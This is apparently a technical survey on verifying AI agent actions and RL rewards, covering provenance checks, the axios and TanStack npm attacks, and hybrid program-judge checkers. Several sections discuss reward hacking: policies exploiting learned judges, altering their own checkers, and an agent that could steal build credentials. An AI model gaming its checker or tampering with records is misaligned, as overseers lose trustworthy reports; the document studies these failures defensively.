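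The translation needed a lot of repair. A program compared the airline rules with the available tools and found structural faults in 37% of the rules. One instruction required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed. Replaying the rules over past conversations caught a different kind of fault. One rule written during development blocked 95.9% of calls to one tool in conversations where the agent had done its job correctly.

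Even a working rule may only approximate what the user wants. In a banking test, one rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. This blocked payments to attackers' accounts, but it also blocked a bill payment the user had asked the agent to make, because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. The code could not distinguish that number from one an attacker had planted in a document.

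### Which links need interpretation

Code can decide whether a link is valid when both sides are recorded in fields with exact meanings. It can check signatures, dates, matching identities, the right to delegate, and whether a grant stays within the limits of the previous one. It can also check for revocation if it has an up-to-date revocation list. A language model can apply these rules too, but it can make mistakes that the code would not.

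A monitor has to interpret a grant that is written in ordinary language or depends on something nobody wrote down. Jing and colleagues also wrote 200 cases in prose, and three security experts agreed unanimously on 186 of them. In one case, someone had withdrawn an approval for an audit while a separate approval for marketing remained active. The experts' final verdict was that the marketing use was still allowed. A strict translation into rules left the question open, because the text didn't restate who had issued the marketing approval.

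Interpreting a grant once, when someone makes it, is usually better than interpreting it every time an agent acts on it, because the person who made the grant can correct the interpretation before anyone signs it. Chen and colleagues recommend either taking requirements only from the user's authenticated words or having the user confirm the list of requirements. Confirmation takes the user's time, and a user who approves long lists without reading them gains little protection.

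In the software release, the manager's delegation might be an email that reads "Priya is looking after the payments code while I'm away". It doesn't specify whether Priya may approve releases, when the authority ends, or whether Priya may pass it to a colleague. A language model can propose a value for each of these fields, and the manager can correct them before signing. Giving a model this job did no measurable harm in the training experiment on access decisions. If the manager leaves the right to delegate blank, the program should treat the answer as no. Similarly, under RFC 5280, a current-format certificate doesn't let its holder issue other certificates if it has no field marking the holder as an authority.

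## What does a provenance record establish about code?

A provenance record is a signed statement of what went into making a piece of software, what came out, and who or what did the work. A program can check a chain of these records exactly, much as a browser checks a chain of certificates. If every check passes, the user knows where the software came from but not whether it is safe. In 2026, attackers repeatedly published malicious code with valid records.

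### How in-toto finds a broken link

Signing each part of a release separately does not protect the release as a whole. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the operating system Linux Mint. Attackers broke into a web server and redirected downloads to a modified disk image. Every package in the image had a signature, but nothing verified the complete image, and within a couple of hours the attackers controlled about a hundred machines.

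The in-toto framework closes such gaps with two kinds of signed file. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, the public keys of the people or machines allowed to perform each one, and rules about the files each step may use and produce. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of the command they ran and the hash of every input and output file.

According to in-toto's *Getting started*, a verifier needs the layout, the records and the owner's public key. The verifying program then:

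1. checks that the owner signed the layout and that it hasn't expired;
2. discards any record without a valid signature from a permitted key, and checks that enough records remain for each step;
3. compares the recorded files with the layout's rules;
4. runs any extra inspections in the layout, such as unpacking the finished package to look for files that no step produced, and applies the rules again.

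Take the stale approval again. Suppose the layout has a review step and a build step, and the build step has this rule:

```
MATCH payments.c WITH PRODUCTS FROM review
```

The rule means that the build must use the exact file that came out of the review. If a developer changes one line after the approval, the two records, with shortened hashes, might be:

| Step | Signed by | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
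| review | Reviewer | `payments.c`: 3f9a… | `payments.c`: 3f9a… |
| build | Build service | `payments.c`: c71e… | `payments`: 84d2… |

Both signatures are valid, so the program applies the rule next. It finds `payments.c` among the build's inputs, looks for a file of the same name among the review's outputs, and compares the hashes. Since c71e… differs from 3f9a…, verification fails. The program detects that the file changed between review and build but does not analyze what the changed line does, so it would also reject a corrected spelling mistake in a comment.

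This depends on the layout having the right rule. If the owner had written `ALLOW payments.c`, which permits any file of that name, the same two records would have passed. The framework's specification, in-toto (2023), states that in-toto won't stop an owner from writing a layout with no code review and an untrusted build server.

Torres-Arias and colleagues assessed which of 30 attacks on software projects between 2010 and early 2019 would have been detected by three real deployments of in-toto. All three would have detected the 23 attacks in which nobody stole a signing key. Counting the seven that did involve a stolen key, the deployments would have detected 25, 27 and 30 attacks. The two higher totals were largely because those deployments required several parties to perform a critical step and report the same result, so one stolen key wasn't enough. Verification added less than 0.6 seconds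 to an installation. The detection totals are the designers' own judgements about past attacks, and their analysis of attacks without stolen keys assumes that developers are honest and their computers secure.

### How far to trust a build record

A build record is only as reliable as the system that produced it. SLSA's *Build* grades build systems on four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
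|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the build happened | Against mistakes, since an attacker can easily forge the record |
| L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the record | Against changes to the package after the build |
| L3 | The service also stops builds from influencing one another or reaching the signing key | Against changes during the build |

A valid L3 record gives strong evidence that a particular service built this package from a particular version of the source, using a particular process, but no evidence that the source is harmless. SLSA's separate rules for source code add records of who made a change and whether it met the project's review requirements. From these records, a program can establish that a second person approved the exact revision, but not that the person read it carefully. The in-toto specification likewise does not protect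 against a developer who follows every step and accidentally introduces a vulnerability.

### Axios: a missing record

On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of axios, a JavaScript library that 174,000 other packages depend on. The attacker published two malicious versions to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) reports that version 1.14.1 had the same source code as the genuine 1.14.0 but listed one new dependency. Installing that dependency ran a script that downloaded software for controlling the victim's computer. The malicious versions were available for about three hours.

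The genuine 1.14.0 came from the project's automated workflow on GitHub, and npm's entry for it listed the workflow as a trusted publisher. The entry for 1.14.1 listed no trusted publisher, because the attacker had published it directly from the maintainer's account. A program could have caught the attack by comparing the two entries.

The package installer pnpm already had such a check, a setting that blocks a release if its publishing evidence is weaker than that of earlier releases. pnpm (2025) had described the setting nearly four months before the attack. The setting ranks releases from a trusted publisher highest, those with only a signed build record next, and those with neither lowest, so version 1.14.1 had dropped from the top to the bottom. But it protects only people who turn it on, and VentureBeat (2026) notes that no gate rejected packages that had lost their provenance.

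The rule also rejects some valid releases. *Trust policy downgrades*, from the documentation of aube, another installer with this rule, lists harmless reasons a release might fail it, such as a maintainer publishing a fix by hand or a project automating releases for one major version but not another. Axios, for example, used trusted publishing for its 1.x versions but still relied on a long-lived password-like token for its 0.x versions. A rule that compares each release with all earlier ones would have caught the other malicious version, 0.30.4, but would probably have rejected a genuine 0.x release too.

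The blog Adventures in Nodeland objects that in this case provenance would have attributed the release to the right person. According to the lead maintainer, whom Solar Designer (2026) quotes in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, the attacker gained access to the maintainer's computer through an elaborate deception that included a fake Slack workspace. Checking provenance would have stopped the actual attack, but the attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and, with more patience, might have been able to send the malicious version through the normal workflow and get a valid record for it.

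### TanStack: valid records for malicious code

Six weeks later, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. All of them had valid provenance records. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) reconstructs the attack:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy of the project. A workflow that measures the size of the packages automatically ran the proposed code, without anyone's approval.
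2. The code put altered dependencies into a cache, a store of files that later workflows reuse. It saved them under the name that TanStack's release workflow would look for.
3. About eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change. The release workflow started, loaded the altered files and ran the attacker's code. That code read a temporary publishing credential from the machine's memory and used it to send packages straight to npm.

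The records correctly named the build service, repository and workflow. A user who checked all three against the expected values would have accepted the packages, as SLSA (2026) points out in its analysis of the attack. The rule that would have caught the axios release would also have accepted them, because they still came from a trusted publisher.

npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2, although some reports described the records as L3. An L3 service must prevent one build from planting files in another build's cache, so it would have stopped this attack. In the terms of in-toto, the release build used an input that no approved step had produced. A layout that required every input to match an earlier output could have exposed this, if the compromised machine still recorded its inputs accurately.

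A program could also have detected that packages appeared on npm during two release runs that both skipped their publishing step. The runs skipped it because the attacker's code broke TanStack's tests, which made both runs fail. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes, but standard tools for checking provenance don't check whether a run succeeded. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the attack from an outside researcher within about half an hour. In its postmortem, TanStack counts the broken tests as luck, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

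Independent rebuilding is a stronger test when builds are reproducible, meaning the same source always gives the same package. Someone else builds the package from the source on separate machines and compares the results. The poisoned packages would not have matched a clean build.

None of these checks helps if the malicious code is already in the approved source, because even a perfect build service will build it into the package. Harness's *ChainDrop npm Worm Shows Why Valid Provenance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point about a worm that affected hundreds of npm packages in August and spread through legitimate publishing workflows. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that later that month attackers published ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted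 Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes another such case from September. A valid record is therefore weak evidence that a package is safe, although a missing one can still be a good reason to reject it.

### Reading the code itself

A provenance record can't show whether code does something harmful. Package scanners try to detect this by inspecting the code, and they can use fixed rules, a trained model or both. A fixed rule could have caught one part of the axios attack, a new dependency that none of the library's code used. A learned judge is better suited to recognizing that the dependency's name imitated a well-known library, or that its install script disguised what it did, because these take more interpretation. The judge would also have to follow the chain into the dependency, since the source code of axios was unchanged.

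Scanners caught the axios attack, but too late to prevent the first infections. VentureBeat reports that the security company Socket flagged it in six minutes, while the first infections came after 89 seconds. A simple program can give scanners more time. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains that, by default, pnpm won't install a release until it is a day old. npm had removed the malicious axios versions long before they reached that age. But the delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception.

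One quick detection doesn't show how often a scanner raises false alarms. Malicious packages are rare, so false alarms can outnumber real detections even when the false alarm rate is low, just as accepted errors outnumber valid proofs when few proofs are valid. If one release in 1,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about 8% of its alarms are correct. An attacker with access to the scanner can also keep rewriting a package until it passes. This doesn't work against a hash comparison, because rewriting the code only changes the hash.

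Ordinary provenance records don't establish whether an AI model wrote a piece of code. They identify the account that submitted a change and the system that built it, but not how the author produced the text. The author's name in a Git repository doesn't establish this either, because whoever makes the change can enter any name. The malicious change in the TanStack attack listed "claude" as its author, with an invented GitHub email address that had no connection to Anthropic's model.

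The signed session records that Kainan and Hershman propose would be much better evidence, because they tie a change to the logs of the agent that made it. Such a record can confirm that an agent was involved, but a missing record doesn't show that none was, because someone may have copied the change from a model that kept no log. A detector that classifies code by its style can still give a verdict when there is no record. Its error rate on unedited samples may not reflect its accuracy in practice, though, because people edit what models write, and someone who wants to hide a model's involvement can ask it to imitate another style. Even a correct verdict doesn't establish whether the code is safe or who approved it.

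### Provenance as a training reward

A developer could use provenance checks to train an AI agent that prepares releases, by rewarding it whenever all the records match. This would teach the agent to follow the release process. But a useless change with complete records would get the same reward as a good one, so the developer would also need to test the code itself.

The agent must also be unable to create or alter the records. TanStack's attacker obtained the publishing credential by running code on the machine that held it, and an agent whose code runs during the build could do the same. A training environment therefore needs the separation that SLSA requires at L3, with the signing key and the layout out of the agent's reach. How policies respond to such a reward is an open question, as it is for long agent tasks in general.

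## How can programs and learned judges be combined?

Answer-matching programs tend to reject too many correct answers, and learned judges tend to accept too many wrong ones, so developers have combined the two in at least five ways. These differ mainly in where the judge's mistakes can affect the result.

### Reviewing only the rejections

The simplest combination uses a model only where the program is weakest. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) first measured how often a rule-based answer checker rejects right answers. A language model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems. The checker rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two larger models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models about one. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary words in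 either the answer or the stored solution.

Such errors matter most early in training, when right answers are scarce, because a prompt whose answers all score zero gives the policy no training signal. At that stage, the checker found no right answer for about half the prompts, compared with 35% for the larger models.

Their remedy is a small model, TinyV, that gives these answers a second reading:

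1. The program compares the policy's answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 if they match.
2. If they don't match, TinyV reads the problem and both answers, then outputs "True" or "False".
3. The answer receives 1 for "True" and 0 for "False".

A seven-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 54.46% on four benchmarks, compared with 51.82% when trained with the program alone. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, which the team had built from problems whose answers are hard to match. Its score rose from 58.64% to 68.68%. Changes on the other three ranged from a 1.2-point fall to a 1-point rise.

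This arrangement removes false negatives but can only add false positives. Suppose the program accepts a share *a₁* of invalid answers and rejects a share *b₁* of valid ones. Among the answers it rejects, the model accepts a share *a₂* of the invalid ones and rejects a share *b₂* of the valid ones. The combined false positive rate is *a₁* + (1 − *a₁*)*a₂*, and the combined false negative rate is *b₁b₂*. The index *J*, which determines how fast a policy learns when errors are random, therefore rises only if

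*b₁*(1 − *b₂*) > (1 − *a₁*)*a₂*.

If the program accepts no wrong answers but rejects 14% of right ones, and the model recovers half of those, the model must accept fewer than 7% of the wrong answers it sees. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. Even a low rate at the start might not last. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a fine-tuned judge in the same position ended up accepting single symbols as answers.

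The program's false positives also remain, because nobody reviews the cases it accepts. If a release checker misses stale approvals, a model that reads only rejected releases won't catch them.

Gupta and Joshi describe a variant that sends only about 10% of the program's rejections to a small model. Training uses the model's verdicts to estimate the program's false negative rate and correct the updates. When a program rejected correct answers in certain formats, the method raised the policy's score from 20.4 to 31.2. The gains with real checkers were only 1.2 to 2.8 points, and nobody has tested the method against an exploitable false positive.

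### Ranking within what the program allows

A judge can also add detail to a program's verdicts without being able to overturn them. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) first compared checkers on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. The best rule-based program accepted 68.4% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. At a low threshold, a reward model for mathematics accepted 91.7% of the right answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. At the strictest threshold tested, it still accepted 18.1% of the wrong answers, and it accepted fewer right ones than the program did.

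Their method, HERO, works as follows:

1. The program divides a prompt's responses into accepted and rejected ones.
2. The reward model scores every response.
3. Within each set, training rescales the scores to a narrow range.
4. Training gives a prompt up to twice the normal weight if its scores vary widely, and as little as half if they hardly vary.

For the rescaling, let *u* be 0 for the lowest score in a set, 1 for the highest, and in proportion between them. The reward is then

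- 1 − *β* + 2*βu* for an accepted response;
- −*α* + 2*αu* for a rejected one.

With *α* = *β* = 0.05, accepted responses receive between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05. As long as *α* + *β* is below 1, no judge score can raise a rejected response above an accepted one.

A four-billion-parameter policy trained with HERO on easily checked problems scored 66.3 on two sets of hard-to-check problems, compared with 57.1 when trained with the program alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. GPT-4o graded these tests, so its errors could affect the comparison. HERO's advantage was much smaller when the training problems were also hard to check. The policy then scored 56.5 with HERO, 54.2 with the program alone and 53.7 with the reward model alone. A reward model ten times larger brought no clear improvement.

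HERO lets training use prompts on which the program gives every response the same verdict, which would otherwise be wasted. But under standard GRPO, the narrow range of the judge's rewards doesn't limit its influence on those prompts. Suppose the program rejects all eight responses, and the rescaled rewards are −0.05 for four of them and 0.05 for the other four. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns these into −1 and +1, so the judge alone determines the update. This may be safer than it sounds, because Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies exploited a process reward model that supplied the whole reward, but not one that was used only when every response had failed.

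A related scheme trains models to write software tools. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes a Python function and a schema, which describes the function's name and inputs. It can then earn three kinds of reward:

- It gets 0.5 if the function and the schema match.
- It gets up to 1 for the share of 16 new questions that a model answers correctly by calling the tool. Right answers reached without the tool don't count.
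- A judge rates the tool's overall quality from 0 to 1. A program halves this score if the function and schema disagree, and replaces it with −0.5 if the code has a syntax error.

If a program can't extract both parts from the response, every reward is zero. Tam and colleagues keep the judge's score separate from the other two rewards so that a poor rating and a failed execution give the policy different signals.

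Halving a score is weaker than a gate, because a mismatched tool with a perfect rating gets the same judge reward as a matching tool rated 0.5. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached about 80% on ten unfamiliar kinds of task, compared with 74% for a 30-billion-parameter model without this training. The comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the reward scheme contributed.

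### Translating for a program

A judge's mistakes have a different effect if it translates an argument and leaves the verdict to a program. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use this division to train a policy on problems without stored answers:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a problem, and a program finds the most common answer.
2. A model translates the problem, with that answer filled in, into up to eight Lean statements.
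3. A second model compares the statements with the original and chooses one that it considers faithful.
4. A third model makes up to 16 attempts to prove the chosen statement, and Lean checks them.
5. If a proof passes, responses with that answer receive 1 and the others receive 0.

The smallest of three policies averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks after this training, compared with 35.56 after training on the true answers. It scored 33.98 with a language-model judge and 32.64 when training rewarded the most common answer. The other two policies matched or slightly outscored their counterparts trained on the true answers.

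Small gaps between the paper's runs may mean little. One run rewarded the policy for giving the most common answer whether or not Lean proved it. By the paper's formulas, this is the same reward as a plain majority vote, yet the smallest policy scored 28.26 in this run and 32.64 in the majority-vote run. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, chance alone can shift the score by more than four points.

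When no proof passes, a fallback reward slightly penalizes the most common answer and favours the second most common. Suppose four responses agree on one answer, three agree on another, and one gives a third. With the settings in the experiments, their rewards are about −0.003, +0.086 and −0.248, respectively. If the third answer is right, training discourages the correct answer the most. Even so, this fallback did better on average than giving every response zero reward.

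Apart from rare bugs, Lean doesn't accept proofs of false statements, but 15.5% of the answers this system accepted in training were wrong. Chen and colleagues trace most of these errors to the translation. A faithful translation of a wrong answer is a false statement and has no proof, so a wrong answer can pass only if the translation changed its meaning. The altered statement may be easy to prove.

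More proof attempts don't help with this. Going from one attempt to 16 raised the share of right answers accepted from about 30% to nearly 90%, but the share of acceptances that were right stayed near 85%. The system was still more precise than a 72-billion-parameter judge, whose acceptances were right 75.9% of the time. On a separate set of 500 problems, about one in eight statements the second model approved was unfaithful.

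The Lean proof also establishes only the answer, so a response that reaches it through invalid steps gets the full reward. This is a serious limitation if the developer cares about the chain. *VeriCoT* (Feng et al., 2025) translates the reasoning itself. A model turns each step into formal logic and lists the premises it relies on, which may come from a source document, an earlier step or common knowledge. A solver then tests whether the step follows. The premises also remain in ordinary language, so a person or a judge can assess them. In tests on logic, legal and biomedical questions, passing this check strongly predicted a correct final answer.

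The same division can work in a larger system. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) starts with a medical example. Evidence supports 95% of a drug recommendation, but the drug's label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidney function is within the safe range. The recommendation would pass if its score counted only support. In Koomullil's design, a model splits the answer into claims and labels the evidence for and against each. A program then adds up the weight of the contradicted claims and blocks the answer if the total is too high. A Lean certificate proves that the program's calculation follows the stated rule.

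On a public set of questions with planted contradictions, this check caught every contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler check based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch every contradiction. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses in earlier rounds, so the result is less convincing than a first attempt would be. In a second test, certificates for an agent's file operations stopped 67% of planted unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The certificates fell short of the 95% target because their rules didn't cover every unsafe action.

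The certificate lists the model's labels as assumptions, so a reader can see what the guarantee depends on, but it doesn't establish that the labels are right. Signed requirement lists for agents have the same weakness, because code enforces whatever requirements the model extracted.

### One argument checked in two ways

Suppose a company requires one approval for a routine change to its software and two for any other change. An AI agent argues:

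1. This change edits only the file `receipt.txt`.
2. That file contains only wording that customers see.
3. Changes to customer wording are routine, so this change is routine.
4. A routine change needs one approval.
5. Priya has approved this version, so the company can release it.

Only the premise in step 3 is informal, since nobody has written down what "routine" means. The change shortens the refund period from 30 days to 15, which the company's managers would not call routine.

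The first way to combine them is to have a program accept or reject each response and a judge rank the accepted ones. The program can compare the file names, the number of approvals and the approved version with the company's records, but it has no test for step 3. The table shows four possible responses, with *α* = *β* = 0.05 and without HERO's weighting of prompts.

| Response | Program | Judge's score | Reward | Value in GRPO |
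|---|---|---|---|---|
| The argument above | Accepts | 4 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| Notices the refund period and asks for a second approval | Accepts | 8 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| Fluent, but relies on approval of an older version | Rejects | 9 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Names the wrong file | Rejects | 2 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

The gate keeps the stale approval near zero even though the judge scored it highest. But the bad argument gets almost as much reinforcement as the good one, even though the judge ranked them correctly. Widening both ranges to 0.4 would reduce the bad argument's value to +0.16 and raise the good one's to +1.41, but the policy would then depend much more on the judge being right.

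If a model translates the argument into logic, a solver can show that the conclusion follows from the company's records and one further premise, "every change to customer wording is routine". The program can't determine whether this premise is true, but it can report that no record supports it. A judge or a manager then only has to decide whether the premise is true, and changing the refund period is an obvious counterexample.

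The translation fails if the model enters "this change is routine" as though it came from the release record. The solver would accept the argument, and nobody would know to ask whether the change is routine. The program should therefore look up the source of every premise and flag any premise without one.

### Training a judge on formal labels

Another way to combine them is to use the program only to label the judge's training data, which avoids some mistakes the judge would otherwise learn from human labels. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large dataset of reasoning steps for training process reward models.

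Kamoi and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind called FoVer. Language models write step-by-step solutions to problems in formal logic and theorem proving. Two formal tools, the solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle, then label each step as correct or incorrect. The researchers train a process reward model on these labels and use it on ordinary arguments without formal tools.

The training did transfer. Across 12 benchmarks, including informal mathematics and questions about what a text implies, the judges picked better answers than the same models without this training. They were also competitive with judges trained on labels from people or stronger models.

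These tests measured only ranking, though, and no policy was training against the judges. A judge used as a reward may need to be much more accurate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it had started, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it.

The judge can still make the same errors as any learned judge, including exploitable ones. Formal labels also teach it whether a step follows from stated facts, but not whether an informal premise is reasonable. In the release example, this training might help with steps 4 and 5 but would help little with the meaning of "routine". A developer could label informal arguments by first translating them into formal language, but translation errors would then end up in the labels.

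### Auditing a cheap checker

The fifth combination keeps an imperfect checker in the training loop and occasionally consults something more reliable. The simplest version swaps in a more reliable checker at fixed intervals. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, preventing a collapse required an exact checker at every second step. A likely reason is that GRPO compares outputs only within a group, so outputs with the trigger still scored higher than the others at each step with the faulty checker, and the exact steps had to undo the effect of that training.

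Moya and colleagues instead audit a sample of the accepted outputs. During training, they calculate the policy change that would make the errors found in the audit less likely. They remove the part that would speed up or slow down overall growth in acceptance, then add the rest to the ordinary update.

Removing that part matters because valid outputs and accepted errors often have much in common, so discouraging the errors can discourage both. Let *g* be the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest and *h* the direction that raises the rate of audited errors fastest. The correction is

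−*λ*(*h* − (*g* · *h* / |*g*|²)*g*),

where *λ* sets its strength. If *g* = (2, 0) and *h* = (1, 1), the part of *h* along *g* is (1, 0), which leaves a correction of −*λ*(0, 1). For a small update, this lowers the rate of errors without changing the rate of acceptance, so the share of valid outputs must rise by the same amount. In a simulation that left that part in, the audits initially reduced valid outputs along with the errors.

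Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was enough in the digit-replacement test, but the researchers had first trained the model on equal shares of correct answers and accepted errors. If only 1% of accepted outputs were invalid, an auditor would need to sample 299 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one invalid output.

Choosing audits selectively can be more effective than doing the same number at random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that rewarded majority answers and obtained true labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems selectively, but not when they chose them at random.

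The remaining errors are those that the audits miss or mislabel. The theory behind the correction assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces, but partial audits can still work if the audited errors resemble the rest. If the policy produces an unfamiliar kind of error, the correction may not address it until an auditor happens to see an example.

### Can a stronger policy defeat any combination?

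There is a general argument that none of these methods solves the underlying problem. A program tests a crude substitute for what its designer wants, so it gives the same reward to an answer the policy worked out and one it obtained by cheating. A learned monitor can catch many such cases, but it has to generalize from a limited number of examples. Once its verdict is part of the reward, the policy is training against the combined checker. Any invalid output that the monitor wrongly accepts then earns reward, and a more capable policy is more likely to find such outputs because it searches more widely. The policy can also get fresh verdicts for as long as training lasts, while the monitor gets more information about what people want only when someone supplies it.

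The best reply is that this argument describes unlimited optimization, and real training runs stop well short of that. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and developers can add what they learn from each failure to the checker. DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, kept retraining its judge on the writer's latest proofs. In another case, which Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers retrained a judge on short texts known to fool it. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the earlier collapses recurred. But the repair was far from complete, because a new search found other texts that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

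Developers can also reduce the policy's incentive to look for errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies that could alter their own checker did so most readily when reward was hard to earn honestly. Removing impossible tasks, or letting the policy report them, should therefore help.

The argument is also weaker when much of the chain is formal. If a rule requires two hashes to match, and the policy can't alter the records, the program tests exactly what the designer wants, so a stronger policy gains nothing by searching for a way around it. The policy can still search for a persuasive but false reason to call a change routine. Developers can limit this by turning informal premises into fixed fields that a person confirms, and by concentrating audits on the remaining informal premises.

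## What does each kind of checker cost in training?

Training with a checker has five costs. The developer pays to compute each verdict. When the checker rejects a valid output, most of the computation that produced it goes to waste, and the same happens when the checker returns no verdict. People have to build and maintain the checker. If the policy learns from outputs the checker wrongly accepted, someone has to find and repair the damage. Researchers have figures for all five in mathematics or code, but nobody seems to have measured them for delegations or build records.

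### Computing the verdicts

Proof checking runs on ordinary processors, but it can delay the expensive GPUs that train the policy. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) used eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to train an eight-billion-parameter model to write Lean proofs. Each training step produced 1,024 proofs. A pool of 64 Lean processes, with a limit of 60 seconds per proof, took about 420 seconds to check them, or 40% of the step's total time.

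A few slow proofs seem to have caused much of the delay. In a separate test, increasing the pool from 32 to 64 processes raised its speed by 15%, but increasing it to 96 added less than 1%. A fast kernel such as con-leche speeds up only the final check, since Lean must first run each proof's commands to build the proof term. Some projects use more hardware; Kimina-Prover's training, for example, used 640 processor cores for checking.

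Speed also depends on the proofs. On 10,000 proofs from a public collection, the team's Lean setup averaged 0.18 seconds per proof, compared with 0.41 seconds in training. *Isabelle Pool Server* (2026) reports speeds of the same order of magnitude for the proof assistant Isabelle, with 32 processes checking about 15 short proof blocks per second.

There are fewer figures for running code. Rajan needed only "a few Docker-hours" (Docker runs programs in isolated containers), but that was for audits, not training. Poor configuration can make tests use more computing than necessary. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that the grading program for 253 coding tasks ran the whole project's tests when only some of them counted. Restricting it to the relevant tests also stopped it from running out of time or memory.

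The cost of a learned judge depends on the model and the number of tokens it processes. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, had models grade answers to medical questions against lists of criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $133.20 per 1,000 answers, while the small open model Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45. Opus used about four times as many tokens, partly because it graded one criterion at a time, but most of the cost difference came from its higher price per token. On the team's own hardware, Gemma used about half a second of H100 time per answer.

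### An illustrative budget for 8,000 responses

Suppose each training step produces 8,000 responses, and the developer has 64 processor cores and eight H100s. A judge that reads and writes 2,000 tokens in total per response processes 16 million tokens per step. The table compares a small judge of this kind with three programs.

| Checker | Time per response | Total for the step | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
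| Program that compares hashes and checks signatures | 0.001 core-seconds | 8 core-seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Program that runs tests | 10 core-seconds | 22 core-hours | 21 minutes |
| Lean | 26 core-seconds | 58 core-hours | 55 minutes |
| Small judge | 0.19 H100-seconds | 0.41 H100-hours | 3 minutes |

The times for the first two programs are assumptions. The Lean row scales up the training measurement by Milikic and colleagues and is probably too high, because a few slow proofs delay a large batch proportionally less than a small one. The judge's row scales down Gemma's time by token count.

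A program can therefore be slower than a learned judge. The comparison that catches a stale approval takes almost no time, but Lean takes about 18 times as long as the judge. If the GPUs sit idle while Lean runs, the developer loses 7.3 H100-hours per step. The GPUs could generate the next batch in the meantime, but they would be using a slightly outdated policy.

At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, 16 million tokens would cost about $0.21 with GPT-OSS-20B, $1.30 with Gemma and $100 with Claude Opus 4.6. Over 1,000 steps, the totals would be about $210, $1,300 and $100,000, respectively. Most of the tokens in their test were input, which usually costs less than output, so a judge that writes long explanations would cost more.

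### Valid outputs that the checker rejects

The index *J*, the share of valid outputs accepted minus the share of invalid ones accepted, gives a rough estimate of how much random rejections slow training. A program that accepts no wrong answers but rejects 14% of right ones has a *J* of 0.86, so training should take about 1/0.86, or 1.16, times as long. Yet extra training didn't help more than the judge that Huang and colleagues added, even though the judge increased training time by 25.7%, more than the estimated 16%. A likely reason is that the program's rejections weren't random, so the policy never got credit for some kinds of right answer.

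Developers can prevent many of these rejections with little effort. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on correct answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. One configuration accepted only 53.8% of them, while another accepted 95.2%. A second reading by a small model can also take little time, since TinyV added only 6% to each training step.

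Learned judges can reject valid outputs too, especially on hard problems, where valid outputs are already scarce. In another study in the same review, a judge without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems, but 49% of those to the hardest quarter. If a policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts and the judge rejects half of its correct responses, the policy needs about 200 attempts for each reward.

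### Proofs that run out of time

A proof that reaches Lean's time limit usually earns no reward, even though it may be valid. Milikic and colleagues found that 870 proofs, or 3.6% of a sample of training proofs, reached the 60-second limit. When they allowed up to 600 seconds for each, Lean finished checking 797, and 463 of those (58%) were valid.

Long proofs take more time to check, so with a strict time limit the policy can end up earning rewards mainly for short chains. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) compares limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it.

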